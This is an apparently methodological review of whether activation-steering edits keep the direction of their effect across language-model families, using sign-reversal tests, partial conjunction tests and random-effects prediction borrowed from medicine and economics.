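Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) give the clearest example in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version fine-tuned for reasoning, which often stops to reconsider ("Wait…"). They extracted a direction for this behaviour from each model, and the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding either direction made the reasoning model reconsider more often, but neither had this effect in the base model. The direction was largely the same in both models and only its use had changed, although this is not a reversal because the base model showed no effect.

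Laubrock's study comes closer to showing a reversal, although the models it tested were not steered. When asked whether short chat messages were AI-written, the post-trained Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Apertus models tended to treat long words and nouns as signs of AI, which was wrong for these messages. OLMo 2 weighted such properties in the opposite way after fine-tuning. Qwen3's base model already had the wrong pattern, so post-training can't be the whole explanation.

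Laubrock then fine-tuned copies of the OLMo 2 base model on the same 20,000 conversations, adding about 2,000 correctly labelled examples of human and AI news articles for some copies. The extra examples improved the model's judgments of newspaper and textbook passages but reversed its judgments of chats. A small difference in training data can therefore reverse how a model uses the same information in its answers. It could plausibly also reverse the effect of an edit, but nobody steered these models to test this.

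The effect of post-training on steering also varies within a family. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) tracks a steering score through two branches of OLMo-3-7B that start from the same base model. Over three stages, the score fell from 1.8 to 0.6 and then 0.3 in the conversation branch, while in the reasoning branch it went from 4.2 to 1.2 and then 6.4. The paper suggests that safety training makes a model harder to steer, but the score can change a lot between stages, as the rise from 1.2 to 6.4 shows.

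Other results suggest that many directions survive post-training. According to *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), a truthfulness direction from base Llama-3.1-8B steers the post-trained versions almost as well as their own directions. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) reports that vectors from post-trained models substantially improve three base models but have only weak effects on small Llama 3.2 base models.

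Whether two models represent a feature with similar directions may depend on who wrote the text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) compares how a base model and its instruction-tuned version represent eight features of text, such as how predictable a token is. The two models mostly used similar directions on text from elsewhere, but on text the tuned model had written, the average similarity was negative for every feature, from −0.06 to −0.38. A direction extracted from prepared texts might therefore fit less well once the model starts writing, which is when most steering takes place.

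To find out whether post-training caused a reversal, a researcher can run the same recipe on both base models. If the effects have the same sign in the base models but opposite signs in the post-trained models, post-training is the likely cause. Applying a base model's direction to its post-trained version then helps show whether post-training changed the direction itself or how the model uses it. If both base models show clear effects with opposite signs, the difference existed before post-training. Base models may follow the task too poorly to show any effect, so a null result in them is weak evidence.

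## Testing whether the direction of an effect holds across families

Looking for the cause of a reversal makes sense only if there is good evidence that the two effects are opposite. Medical statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1980s, because a drug that helps men and harms women calls for a different decision than a drug that helps men more than women. *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction* (Boos, Brownie and Zhang, 1996) uses two terms that Peto introduced in 1982. An interaction is quantitative if an effect differs between groups only in size, and qualitative if it differs in direction. A sign reversal between two language models is a qualitative interaction, with models in place of patient groups.

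### Are two effects really opposite?

Two estimates can differ significantly and have opposite signs without being good evidence of a reversal. *Detecting Qualitative Interaction* (Bayman, Chaloner and Cowles, 2014) gives an example from a trial that cooled patients during surgery on a brain aneurysm. Among men, 69% of the cooled patients had a good outcome, compared with 57% of those who were not cooled. Among women, the figures were 64% and 66%. The difference between the two effects was significant (p = 0.03), but the women's effect was only about 0.4 standard errors below zero, so it could easily have been noise.

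The usual test for a qualitative interaction, which Gail and Simon published in 1985, requires evidence on both sides of zero. It divides each group's effect by its standard error to get a z-score, then computes

Q = the smaller of (sum of z² over the positive effects) and (sum of z² over the negative effects)

Q is large only if some effects are clearly positive and others are clearly negative. *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative* (2017) describes the problem as two questions. One is whether the data rule out that every effect is zero or positive, and the other is whether they rule out that every effect is zero or negative. A reversal requires ruling out both, so the evidence for it is only as strong as the weaker of the two results.

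With two groups, Q is the smaller of the two squared z-scores, and the p-value is half the probability that a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom exceeds Q. The critical value at the 5% level is 2.71, or 1.645 squared, so both effects have to be at least 1.645 standard errors from zero, in opposite directions. The squared z-score for the women in the surgery trial is about 0.15, far below 2.71.

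Fafuła's confidence figures pass easily. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so the published intervals give

Gemma: standard error = 0.004/3.92 = 0.0010, z = −0.008/0.0010 ≈ −8

Qwen: standard error = 0.023/3.92 = 0.0059, z = 0.109/0.0059 ≈ +19

Without the intermediate rounding, Gemma's z-score is −7.84 and Q is about 61. The published figures have only three decimals, but even the least favourable rounding would leave Q at about 35.

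The test assumes that the estimates are independent and roughly normal, with known standard errors. Independence is doubtful here because both estimates use market news from about the same 18 weeks. *Testing Sign Congruence Between Two Parameters* (Miller, Molinari and Stoye, 2024) shows that this doesn't matter much, because the version of the test for two correlated estimates keeps the cutoff of 1.64 unless the correlation is below about −0.75. Standard errors based on 18 weeks are also imprecise, but a z-score of −8 is so far past the cutoff that this is unlikely to change the result.

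The two tests can each use the 5% level without correction because both have to pass. A false alarm is most likely when the effect is exactly zero in one model and huge in the other. The huge effect is certain to pass, so the false alarm rate is the 5% chance that the estimate of the zero effect falls beyond the 1.64 cutoff on the opposite side. If both effects are zero, the rate is only 2 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.5%, so the test is very conservative when both effects are small. According to Miller and colleagues, Slough and Tyson use a stricter correction, which raises the cutoff to 1.96 for two estimates.

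The direction of an effect can be clear even when the effect is too small to matter. In Bayman and colleagues' Bayesian analysis of the surgery trial, the probability of a reversal of any size between men and women rose from 16% before the data to 64% after it. When they required a clinically meaningful effect in each direction, which they set at about 10 percentage points, the probability was practically zero. Gemma's drop in confidence would fail a similar requirement if only shifts of 0.02 or more matter to a user, because the interval from −0.010 to −0.006 rules out a drop that large.

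Sampling error does not plausibly explain the opposite signs in these two pairs of checkpoints. But the result is very weak evidence about model families in general. Stated confidence fell in one of the two families. If those two were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of families in which it falls would run from 1% to 99%.

### Reversals among several models

With more groups, the negative and positive sums have more chances to grow by luck, so the critical value rises. SAS's *The FREQ Procedure*, the manual page for a statistics program, gives the p-value for any number of groups q:

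p = Σ P(χ²ₕ > Q) × B(h), summed over h from 1 to q − 1

Here χ²ₕ is a chi-squared variable with h degrees of freedom, and B(h) is the probability of h heads in q − 1 tosses of a fair coin. The 5% critical value is 4.23 for three groups and 5.43 for four.

Raj tested steering to reduce sycophancy on political questions in four models, and sycophancy appeared to rise in Mistral. The table gives z-scores calculated from the published intervals.

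| Model | Reduction in sycophancy (points) | Standard error | z | z² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.8 | 1.73 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0 | 1.30 | 5.4 | 29.0 |
| Mistral 7B | −2.6 | 1.35 | −1.9 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.5 | 1.15 | 7.4 | 54.8 |

The positive sum is 84 and the negative sum is 3.7, so Q is 3.7 and p is about 0.12. Someone who compared only Mistral and Qwen would use the critical value for two groups and find a significant reversal (p = 0.03). This is valid if they chose the pair in advance, but not if they chose it because its results looked most different. The evidence that DoLa has opposite effects on Llama 1 7B and Qwen 2 72B also weakens when more models are included. For that pair alone, p is about 0.02, but it is about 0.2 for all ten models that Da Silva and colleagues tested.

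A non-significant result from the Gail–Simon test is weak evidence that the signs agree, because the test often misses real reversals. Boos and colleagues consider a trial in ten hospitals that is just large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting the average effect. If the treatment has the opposite effect in two of the hospitals, equal in size to the overall average, the test has at most a 35% chance of finding the reversal. If the effect is reversed in only one hospital, the chance is at most 22%. A survey of ten model families with just enough prompts to establish the average effect would have the same problem. Researchers who edit models can fix it more easily than doctors can, by running more prompts in every family.

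If an effect is significant in one family but not in another, it may still be present in the second. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, the rise in flipped answers after ablation in Llama-8B was only 0.8 standard errors from zero, which doesn't support a reversal. The interval also includes a fall of 2 points, which would be in the same direction as the effect in Qwen. Hudson and Shojaie (2020), in *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine*, show that standard tests can't establish that an effect is present in one group and absent in another, because no amount of data can show that an effect is exactly zero. They suggest testing whether the larger effect is at least some chosen multiple of the smaller one.

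There is also a limit to how useful it is to know that a reversal exists somewhere. If an edit has the intended effect in 95% of families and the opposite effect in 5%, the chance that a random set of K families contains both signs is

1 − 0.95ᴷ − 0.05ᴷ

If an edit independently has a 5% chance of reversing in each family, the chance of at least one reversal is about 10% for two families and 51% for 14. A large survey will therefore often contain a reversal even when the edit nearly always works, and someone deciding whether to reuse the edit needs to know how many families show an effect in the same direction.

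### In how many families does the sign hold?

Testing each family separately and counting the significant results isn't valid, though researchers usually compare language-processing algorithms on several datasets this way, as Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017) point out in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*. Each test has its own 5% chance of a false positive, so if an edit has no effect in any of six families, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁶ = 26%.

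The partial conjunction test, which Benjamini and Heller developed in 2008, limits the chance of overstating the count. *Elements of External Validity*, a paper on generalizing from experiments in political science, uses it to test whether the sign of an effect generalizes. The test starts with a one-sided p-value for each family, which is small if the effect is clearly in the predicted direction and close to 1 if it is clearly in the opposite one. After sorting these from smallest to largest, the p-value for the claim that the effect has the predicted sign in at least r of K families is

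adjusted p = (K − r + 1) × (the r-th smallest p-value)

Suppose a formality edit gives p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.60 in six families. The last column of the table uses a different formula, explained below.

| Claim: formality rises in at least | r-th smallest p-value | Multiply by | Adjusted p | Adjusted p if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 family | 0.001 | 6 | 0.006 | < 0.001 |
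| 2 families | 0.004 | 5 | 0.02 | < 0.001 |
| 3 families | 0.01 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| 4 families | 0.02 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.015 |
| 5 families | 0.03 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 6 families | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The count includes every row before the first adjusted value above 0.05. These data support a claim about three families, although five of the six results are significant on their own.

The fourth row shows where the multiplier comes from. If the edit raises formality in only three families, those three could produce the three smallest p-values, however small, so those p-values aren't evidence against this possibility. The edit doesn't raise formality in the other three families, so the chance that at least one of them gives a p-value of 0.02 or less is at most 3 × 0.02 = 0.06, which is just too high to rule the possibility out.

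This argument holds however the p-values depend on one another, which is useful when every family gets the same prompts. If the p-values are independent, Fisher's method is usually more powerful. For each r, it drops the r − 1 smallest p-values, adds up −2 log p for the rest, and compares the sum with a chi-squared distribution with 2(K − r + 1) degrees of freedom. In the example, this supports four families instead of three. Dror and colleagues recommend the first formula when the dependence is unknown.

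Showing how many families have the effect is sometimes easier than showing which ones do. In the example, the first formula supports naming the three families with the smallest p-values, because its thresholds match those of Holm's method, a standard way of testing several hypotheses individually. Fisher's method raises the count to four but doesn't show which family is the fourth.

Trying every value of r requires no further correction because the claims are nested. A sign that holds in at least three families also holds in at least two. Wang and Owen (2015) note in *Admissibility in partial conjunction testing* that trying every r also gives a confidence interval for the share of studies with an effect. In the example, that share is at least half of the six families.

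The calculation assumes that the researcher predicted the direction. That is reasonable for the behaviour an edit is supposed to change, but often not for side effects. Without a prediction, the standard approach is to run the test in both directions and double the smaller p-value. The p-value in the third row then becomes 0.08, and the data support only the claim that at least two families share a sign. Djordjilović, Sofer and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Directional replicability*, prove that the doubling is unnecessary when r is greater than (K + 1)/2, provided the estimates are independent and normal. With six families, r must be at least 4, so the result doesn't cover the claim about three families.

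A more serious limitation is that the test does not show what happens in the remaining families. Djordjilović and colleagues point out that an effect that is positive in three of four studies can still be negative in the fourth. Suppose the last p-value in the example were 0.9995 instead of 0.60. Formality would then clearly fall in the sixth family, but the first formula would still give the same adjusted p-values for the first five claims. Researchers should therefore also test the opposite direction. The sixth family's p-value for a fall is 1 − 0.9995 = 0.0005, which the adjustment multiplies by 6 to give 0.003. With an error rate of 2.5% for each direction, which keeps the total at 5%, the data would show a rise in at least two families and a fall in at least one.

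Heller and Solari (2023), in *Simultaneous directional inference*, developed a method that gives limits on both counts at once, and these are often tighter. A lower limit on one count also sets an upper limit on the other. If the edit lowers formality in at least one of six families, it can raise formality in at most five.

### From the tested families to another one

None of these tests supports a conclusion about a seventh family without a further assumption. *Elements of External Validity* proposes the range assumption, which is that the effect in the target lies between the smallest and largest true effects in the cases studied. Under this assumption, if all the studied effects are positive, the target's effect must be positive too. To make the assumption believable, researchers choose cases they expect to respond very differently, which the paper calls purposive variation.

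In Fafuła's results, whether we can predict the direction of an effect in another family depends on the outcome. Abliteration made both Gemma and Qwen more optimistic, so if its effect in a Llama model lies between the two true effects, it makes that model more optimistic too. Stated confidence fell slightly in one model and rose a lot in the other, so the same assumption doesn't predict the direction for Llama.

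Two families are a weak basis for assuming that the effect in a new family will fall within the range already observed. If families were random draws, the new effect would fall between the lowest and highest of K earlier effects with probability (K − 1)/(K + 1), which is one in three for two families and five in seven for six. Purposive variation is meant to raise this probability by deliberately including extreme cases.

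The assumption also limits how the partial conjunction test can be used for prediction, because it implies a positive effect in the target only if the effect is positive in all K families. If the test supports a positive effect in at least three of six families, the other three could have negative effects, and the target could resemble one of those. Only the last row, which tests whether all six effects are positive, is therefore relevant to a prediction about another family. It needs no multiplier, because the claim passes if each p-value is below 0.05. The other rows describe how widely the sign holds among the families tested.

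The supplement to *Elements of External Validity* applies the test to Metaketa I, a set of coordinated experiments on whether information about politicians' performance changes how people vote. The experiments had six sites in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda. Each site produced separate estimates for voters who received good news and voters who received bad news, giving 12 estimates per outcome. Predicting the sign of the effect in Nigeria would require assuming that the effect there lies within the range of those 12. The analysis didn't reach that step, because the test couldn't show that even one of the 12 effects was in the predicted direction.

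The range assumption concerns effects, which nobody knows before testing, so a researcher has to choose families by properties that might influence the effect. For an edit, good choices would include:

- a family that rarely shows the behaviour the edit removes, as Gemma rarely loops;
- families in which the concept forms early and families in which it forms late;
- for ablation, families whose average activations have components of opposite sign along the direction;
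- the family that seems most likely to reverse, according to whatever theory the researcher has.

Including the family where a reversal seems most likely strengthens the argument most. If the edit keeps its sign there, a reversal in an ordinary family is less of a worry. An edit would be more likely to keep its sign across five families that all resemble Llama, but the range assumption would then be harder to believe for families unlike Llama. Researchers have to choose the families before seeing the results, since dropping one that reversed would defeat the purpose of the test.

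If the total number of runs is fixed, adding families leaves fewer prompts for each, which makes each family's estimate less precise. The supplement recommends getting enough variation first, since there are other ways to improve precision. This advice suits language models because running extra prompts usually takes little compute.

### What an unbroken run shows

Suppose an edit has kept its sign in every family so far. If a share q of all families reverse, the chance of seeing none in n independent families is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that the data leave plausible:

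upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Families without a reversal | 95% upper bound on the share that reverse |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

The optimism effect in Fafuła's study had the same direction in both families tested, so by this calculation alone it could reverse in as many as 78% of families. The survey by Da Silva and colleagues has nine or 14 families, depending on how the models are grouped. Even if no family in a survey of that size showed a reversal, the result would be compatible with a reversal in a fifth to a quarter of families. Lowering the bound to 5% would take 59 families without a reversal, more than any of the surveys discussed here has tested.

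The bound also assumes that a reversal would have been visible in each family. Studies often count a family with a wide interval around zero as "no reversal", although its effect could be reversed. If a study would detect a reversal only half the time, the bound doubles, from 19% to 39% for 14 families. A stricter rule is to count a family as "no reversal" only when its effect is clearly in the expected direction, and to report unclear families separately.

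### Why families aren't independent

The formula treats each family as an independent draw, but model families are related in several ways. Developers train on overlapping collections of web text, so a misleading association in that text can end up in many models. They also copy one another's designs, and many open models closely follow Llama's architecture. Some developers train models on the output of other models, a practice called distillation. DeepSeek's R1-Distill models, for example, are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on text written by its own R1 model, so it isn't obvious which family each one belongs to.

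When model families are related, a run of matching results contains fewer independent results than it appears to. If 14 families came from only four lineages, and all members of a lineage responded to the edit alike, the study would contain four independent results. The upper bound would then be 53% of lineages, compared with 19% of families if all 14 were independent. Real families fall somewhere between these extremes, and nobody has measured where. Their position may also differ between edits, because two families could share the data that shapes one concept but not the data that shapes another.

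P-values adjusted for unknown dependence account for errors that families share because they received the same prompts. They don't correct for relatedness among the families, because the estimates can be accurate for every tested family and still come from a narrow group. The best protection is to choose families from developers with different data and methods, and to count a distilled model, its teacher and its base as one family. Projects that publish their training data, such as OLMo and Apertus, are especially useful because researchers can check how much of it overlaps.

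Running more prompts doesn't help with relatedness, and it can't make up for having few families. Suppose the true effect varies between families with a standard deviation of 8 points, and between prompts within a family with a standard deviation of 40. With K independent families and n separate prompts in each, the standard error of the average effect across families is

√(8²/K + 40²/(Kn))

Two families with 100 prompts each give a standard error of 6.3 points. Using 10,000 prompts per family lowers it only to 5.7, because the first term doesn't depend on n. Eight families with 100 prompts each lower it to 3.2, with a small fraction of the runs needed for two families with 10,000 prompts each.

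Fafuła resampled whole weeks for a similar reason, since repeated samples of one decision are "not independent bets". For a claim about model families, the study's 21,600 decisions count as two observations.

Many successful tests can still leave the same gap. The supplement to *Elements of External Validity* re-analyses a lab experiment by Young on whether fear makes opposition supporters less willing to express dissent. The experiment used two ways of inducing fear and 13 measures of dissent, which gave 26 estimates. The adjusted p-value was below 0.05 even for the claim that all 26 had the predicted sign. This is strong evidence that the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the measure or on how the researcher induced fear. But all the data came from Zimbabwe, and the supplement says that the experiment offers no clear opportunity to test whether the result holds in other contexts.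 Similarly, 26 successful tests of an edit in Qwen don't test whether its effect has the same direction in Llama.

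## Predicting the effect in a family that has not been tested

The simplest forecast for an untested family uses only the effects measured in other families. Better forecasts add the new model's general properties, then its activations, and finally its response to the edit on a small set of prompts.

### Averaging over the families already tested

Suppose a formality edit has effects of +16, +10, +8, 0 and −4 points in five families, and that each test used so many prompts that sampling noise is negligible. The mean is +6 and the standard deviation is 8. The random-effects model treats each family's true effect as a draw from a normal distribution:

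true effect in a family = μ + (a deviation with standard deviation τ)

estimate for a family = true effect + (sampling noise with standard deviation s)

Here μ is the average effect over families and τ is the real spread between them. In the example, μ is about 6 and τ is about 8. Noisier tests widen the observed spread, so the researcher has to subtract the noise. If the estimates had a standard deviation of 10 and each had a standard error of 6, τ would also be √(10² − 6²) = 8.

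If the mean effect is 6 and τ is 8, zero lies 0.75 standard deviations below the mean. About 23% of a normal distribution lies below that point, so the edit would lower formality in about 23% of families.

A confidence interval for the mean doesn't show this. The standard error of the mean is 8/√5 = 3.6, and the usual 95% interval runs from −1 to +13. That is a range for the average over families, and it shrinks as researchers test more of them. A prediction interval for the next family also has to include the spread between families:

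6 ± 3.18 × √(8² + 8²/5) = 6 ± 28, or about −22 to +34

The multiplier is 3.18 instead of 1.96 because five families give only a rough estimate of τ. With 50 families and the same mean and spread, the confidence interval would run from +3.8 to +8.2 and the prediction interval from −10 to +22. The average effect would be clearly positive, but the effect would still be negative in 23% of families.

The 23% estimate is uncertain because the results from five families are compatible with any τ from 4.8 to 23. If the mean is +6, 11% of families would show a reversal at the lower end of that range and 40% at the upper end.

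### How well this works for development programmes

Economists have tried this kind of prediction on anti-poverty programmes. *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2019) used 635 evaluations of 20 types of programme, such as bed nets and cash transfers. Vivalt fitted a random-effects model to each pair of programme and outcome, then calculated how often the model would correctly predict the sign of the effect in a similar study. The median was 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. Only a few pairs reached 90%, including bed nets and malaria. For microfinance, most outcomes were only slightly above 50%.

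Predictions of size were worse, with a typical error of 2.15 times the mean effect. The two medians are consistent, because if τ is 2.15 times the mean, about 68% of settings share the mean's sign. The figures in the published version, Vivalt (2020), are slightly less favourable. *Generalisability*, a chapter of an online guide to trial design, reports them as 61% for the sign and an error of about 249% for the size. In 2016, Vivalt wrote on an Inter-American Development Bank blog that predictions of later studies from earlier ones rarely came within 50% of the observed value, whatever the method.

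The 2019 analysis also sorts 57 pairs into thirds by the size of the mean effect and into thirds by the spread. The table gives the probability of predicting the right sign, with the number of pairs in brackets.

| Mean effect | Small spread | Medium spread | Large spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 69% (14) | 54% (4) | 53% (1) |
| Medium | 77% (4) | 62% (10) | 53% (5) |
| Large | 98% (1) | 81% (5) | 66% (13) |

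A large mean makes the sign easier to predict if the spread stays the same, but programmes with large mean effects usually had large spreads too. The 13 pairs with a large mean and a large spread were no more predictable than the 14 with neither. If edits behave similarly, a strong average effect in the tested families is not enough to predict the sign in a new one, and researchers need to report τ along with the mean.

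*Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions* (Meager, 2019) applied a similar model to seven randomized experiments, each in a different country. Access to small loans raised household business profits by an average of about $7 per two weeks, compared with profits of about $95 in the control groups. For a new site, the model gave a 25% chance of a negative effect, a 50% chance of one between $0 and $11, and a 25% chance of a larger one. The 95% prediction interval was almost three times as wide as the interval from pooling all the data.

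Pooling can even overstate the evidence about the average effect. The pooled interval for business revenue, +$4.6 to +$40.4, excludes zero. When Meager allowed the effect to vary between countries, the interval widened to −$1.4 to +$43.5, which includes zero.

Meager attributes about 60% of the observed variation between studies to sampling noise, while Vivalt attributes 9%. The two analyses use different data, and Meager's includes only randomized experiments. Researchers who edit models can reduce this noise by running more prompts, so in a large survey most of the variation between families should reflect real differences.

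The prediction applies only to a family that is exchangeable with those studied, meaning that nobody could have ranked their effects in advance. Model families often don't meet this condition. For example, anyone who knew that Gemma rarely gets stuck in loops could have expected Astra's edit to do less in Gemma than in Qwen. Families that share training data or ancestry also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

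In Meager's study, the loans had close to zero effect on profit in every country among households that had no business beforehand. Among households that already had one, the effect was larger on average but varied much more. Similarly, it may be easier to predict that an edit will do nothing, because the model has no loops to remove, than to predict the direction of an effect.

It would help to know whether τ is likely to be high before testing many families. In a post about an earlier version of the paper, Vivalt reports that programmes whose effects had larger standard deviations within studies also tended to have a larger τ² between studies (correlation 0.54). The relationship was much noisier for single studies. An edit whose effect varies widely between prompts in one family might therefore also vary widely between families, but nobody seems to have checked.

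### Using properties of the new model

A forecast can improve if the effect depends on something that researchers can measure in the new model before they edit it. Useful candidates include:

- how often the unedited model shows the behaviour, and whether its scores are near a floor or ceiling;
- the average of g·v over the test prompts, which predicts the sign of a small edit;
- for ablation, the average activation's component along the direction;
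- the depth at which the model represents the concept most clearly, compared with the layer to be edited;
- how well the contrast pairs agree with one another.

Suppose one of these explains enough of the differences between families to reduce the remaining τ from 8 to 5. If the predicted effect for the new family is still +6, the chance of a reversal falls from 23% to about 12%.

In development economics, the gains from adding an explanatory variable were uneven. For each of ten pairs of programme and outcome, Vivalt chose the single variable that best fitted the results. For deworming and children's weight, this cut the unexplained variance between studies (τ²) by about two-thirds. For cash transfers and labour force participation, τ² rose slightly. Choosing the best-fitting variable makes the improvement look larger than it would be on new studies.

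The main difficulty is that few families have been tested. With five families and four moderators, a regression can fit every effect exactly, even if the moderators are unrelated to the edit's effect. Meager had seven experiments and at least seven characteristics that might matter, such as interest rate and loan size. Meager used ridge regression, which keeps coefficients small unless the data strongly support larger ones, and interpreted only the ranking of the coefficients. Even a regression that fits well would predict the effect in a new family correctly only if unmeasured differences between families don't matter, an assumption called the contextual exclusion restriction.

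### Finding the assumption that decides the sign

Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026), in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, address the same shortage of sites. They keep every set of coefficients that fits the data and their stated assumptions, rather than choosing one, and report the smallest and largest effects these sets allow in the target.

Suppose a formality edit raises formality by 9 points in a model with neither reasoning training nor distillation, and lowers it by 3 points in a model with both. The target has reasoning training but isn't distilled. If the two properties have separate, additive influences a and b, the results show that

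a + b = −3 − 9 = −12

The effect in the target is 9 + a, which could be anything, because many values of a and b add up to −12. Now suppose that neither property can change the effect by more than M points in either direction:

| Limit M | Possible values of a | Effect in the target |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 to −2 | −1 to +7 |
| 8 | −8 to −4 | +1 to +5 |
| 5 | none | assumptions contradict the data |

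The edit keeps its sign in the target if M is below 9 points. A reader can accept this prediction only if they are confident that reasoning training couldn't shift the effect by 10 points. If M is below 6, the assumptions can't be right, because two shifts of less than 6 points can't add up to 12.

Boyarsky and colleagues tested the method on the seven microcredit experiments by predicting the effect on revenue in one country from the other six. Six countries provide only five independent comparisons, but the model had nine terms for the loans' characteristics and their combinations, so the data left at least four combinations of coefficients undetermined.

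For Bosnia, limiting the size of every coefficient didn't determine the sign of the effect, and neither did assuming that higher interest rates don't make the loans more beneficial. A third assumption, that every interaction and squared term is no larger than any of the direct effects, did determine it. The range had been about 4,390 wide and shrank to between 37 and 127, which includes the 79.8 found in the Bosnian experiment.

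The success is fragile. Removing any one of the six countries made the sign impossible to determine again, and so did weakening the third assumption. In four of seven random splits of the data, no coefficients fitted both the data and the assumptions. After allowing for sampling error, the range for Bosnia was about −1,070 to +1,407. For Morocco, where the true effect was almost the same as in Bosnia, the three assumptions together gave a range of −1,653 to +4,763. Morocco differed from the other countries in ways that the assumptions didn't cover.

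For edits, the method would mainly help by making clear which assumption determines the sign of the predicted effect. It also shows when a new family lies far outside the tested ones, as Morocco did. It can't make a prediction from two or three families reliable without assumptions that few people would accept.

### How many families a survey needs

A survey is also a poor basis for prediction if a similar survey would have found something different. Matteucci and Neumann (2026), in *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies*, measure this risk by the probability that two independent studies of the same size would give results within a chosen tolerance of each other. They measure the distance between the two sets of results with the maximum mean discrepancy, which uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two results are. The choice of kernel therefore determines which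 differences count.

The kernel could compare surveys of an edit using only the signs of its effects. The distance between two surveys would then be proportional to the difference in the share of families where the edit reverses. If an edit reverses in 23% of families, two independent surveys of five families each would have the same number of reversals only 30% of the time. With 100 families each, their shares would be within 10 percentage points of each other about 92% of the time.

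Matteucci and Neumann prove that a given percentile of the distance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of conditions tested. A small preliminary survey can therefore show how large the full one should be. If the 95th percentile is 0.6 for surveys of five families and the largest acceptable value is 0.3, the full survey needs about 5 × (0.6/0.3)² = 20 families.

One simulated study ranked ways of preparing data for classifiers, adding ten datasets at a time and re-estimating the required number after each addition. The procedure stopped at 20 datasets with an estimate of 13, which fell only to 12 with 30 or 40 datasets. But the procedure assumes that researchers can draw conditions independently from a pool that represents the population, which is more realistic for datasets than for model families. Twenty families would also be more than any survey discussed so far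 has covered.

Agreement between surveys doesn't make the next family predictable. Two large surveys could both find that an edit's effect reverses in about 23% of families, and the chance of a reversal in the next family would still be about 23%.

### Forecasting from the model's unedited activations

Researchers with access to the new model's weights can forecast an edit's effects in that particular model. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) does this for 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

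They first measured the side effects directly, by steering each model towards one behaviour at a time, at five strengths, and having another model score the replies for all 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, typically 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Steering along random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points.

The similarity between two steering vectors was a poor guide to these side effects, partly because cosine similarity is the same in both directions and side effects often aren't. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with a significant effect in both directions, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs.

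The forecast needs two things, and Ong and colleagues learned both from 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary replies per model. One is a matrix W that predicts the activation four or five layers after the edit from the activation at the edited layer. The other is a linear probe r for each behaviour, which predicts its score from the later activation. For a steering vector v, the forecast is

predicted side effect = r·(Wv)

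A positive value of (Wᵀr)·v means that steering should strengthen the behaviour. This product approximates g·v with little compute, using Wᵀr in place of the gradient g. Wᵀr differs from the gradient because W captures how activations vary together in ordinary text, which may not match how later layers respond to steering. In practice, this difference seems to matter little. When Ong and colleagues replaced Wv with the shift that steering actually caused, the forecasts improved only modestly, so most of the error came from the probes.

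For the tenth of side effects that it predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. Its predictions of size were weaker, with a correlation of between 0.27 and 0.39 with the measured ranking of side effects. Knowing which behaviours usually respond to steering was a better way to find the largest effects.

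Its accuracy on a new family is also unknown, since two of the three models are Gemmas. It needs a vector that already works in the target model, which Ong and colleagues established by steering the model and scoring the intended behaviour, so it can't predict whether the main effect will reverse. The headline results cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model for which the probes were reliable.

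As a rough calculation, suppose results from other families give a 77% chance that a side effect is positive, and the forecast is right 73% of the time whichever sign it predicts. If the two sources make independent errors, a positive forecast raises the chance to 90%, while a negative one lowers it to 55%, which leaves the sign almost undecided. The forecast is therefore useful for deciding which side effects to test first.

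### Translating a vector from another model

Instead of extracting a new vector in the target model, researchers can translate one that works elsewhere. They run both models on the same texts, pair up the activations, and fit a map from model A to model B:

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

A steering vector v is a difference between activations, so the map's constant b cancels and the translated vector is Mv. If model B were a rotated copy of model A, M would be the rotation and the translation would be exact. Tokens don't line up one to one between families, so the researcher has to pair activations at comparable points, such as the ends of sentences. The length of Mv depends on how the researcher fitted the map, so the researcher also has to rescale it to a suitable strength.

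*Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues, 2025) reports using learned maps to transfer steering vectors successfully in experiments with Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The vectors were for removing backdoors and refusing harmful requests, and the work aimed to use small models to align larger ones. The results show that a transferred vector can keep its intended effect, but not how often transfer fails for other behaviours or whether side effects keep their sign.

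Translating a vector with a fitted map will probably fail in some cases, for two reasons. First, the map reflects what tends to occur together in the texts used to fit it. If formal passages are usually long, a formality vector from model A may become a mixture of formality and length in model B. Second, even a perfect translation captures only how the models represent formality, and model B's later layers may use the concept differently.

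Translating a vector from model A to model B can help explain a reversal. If the translated vector, Mv, closely matches the one extracted in B, but the two models respond in opposite ways, the difference probably lies in how they use the direction. If the translated vector has the intended effect and B's own vector doesn't, the problem is more likely the extraction in B.

### Running a pilot in the target model

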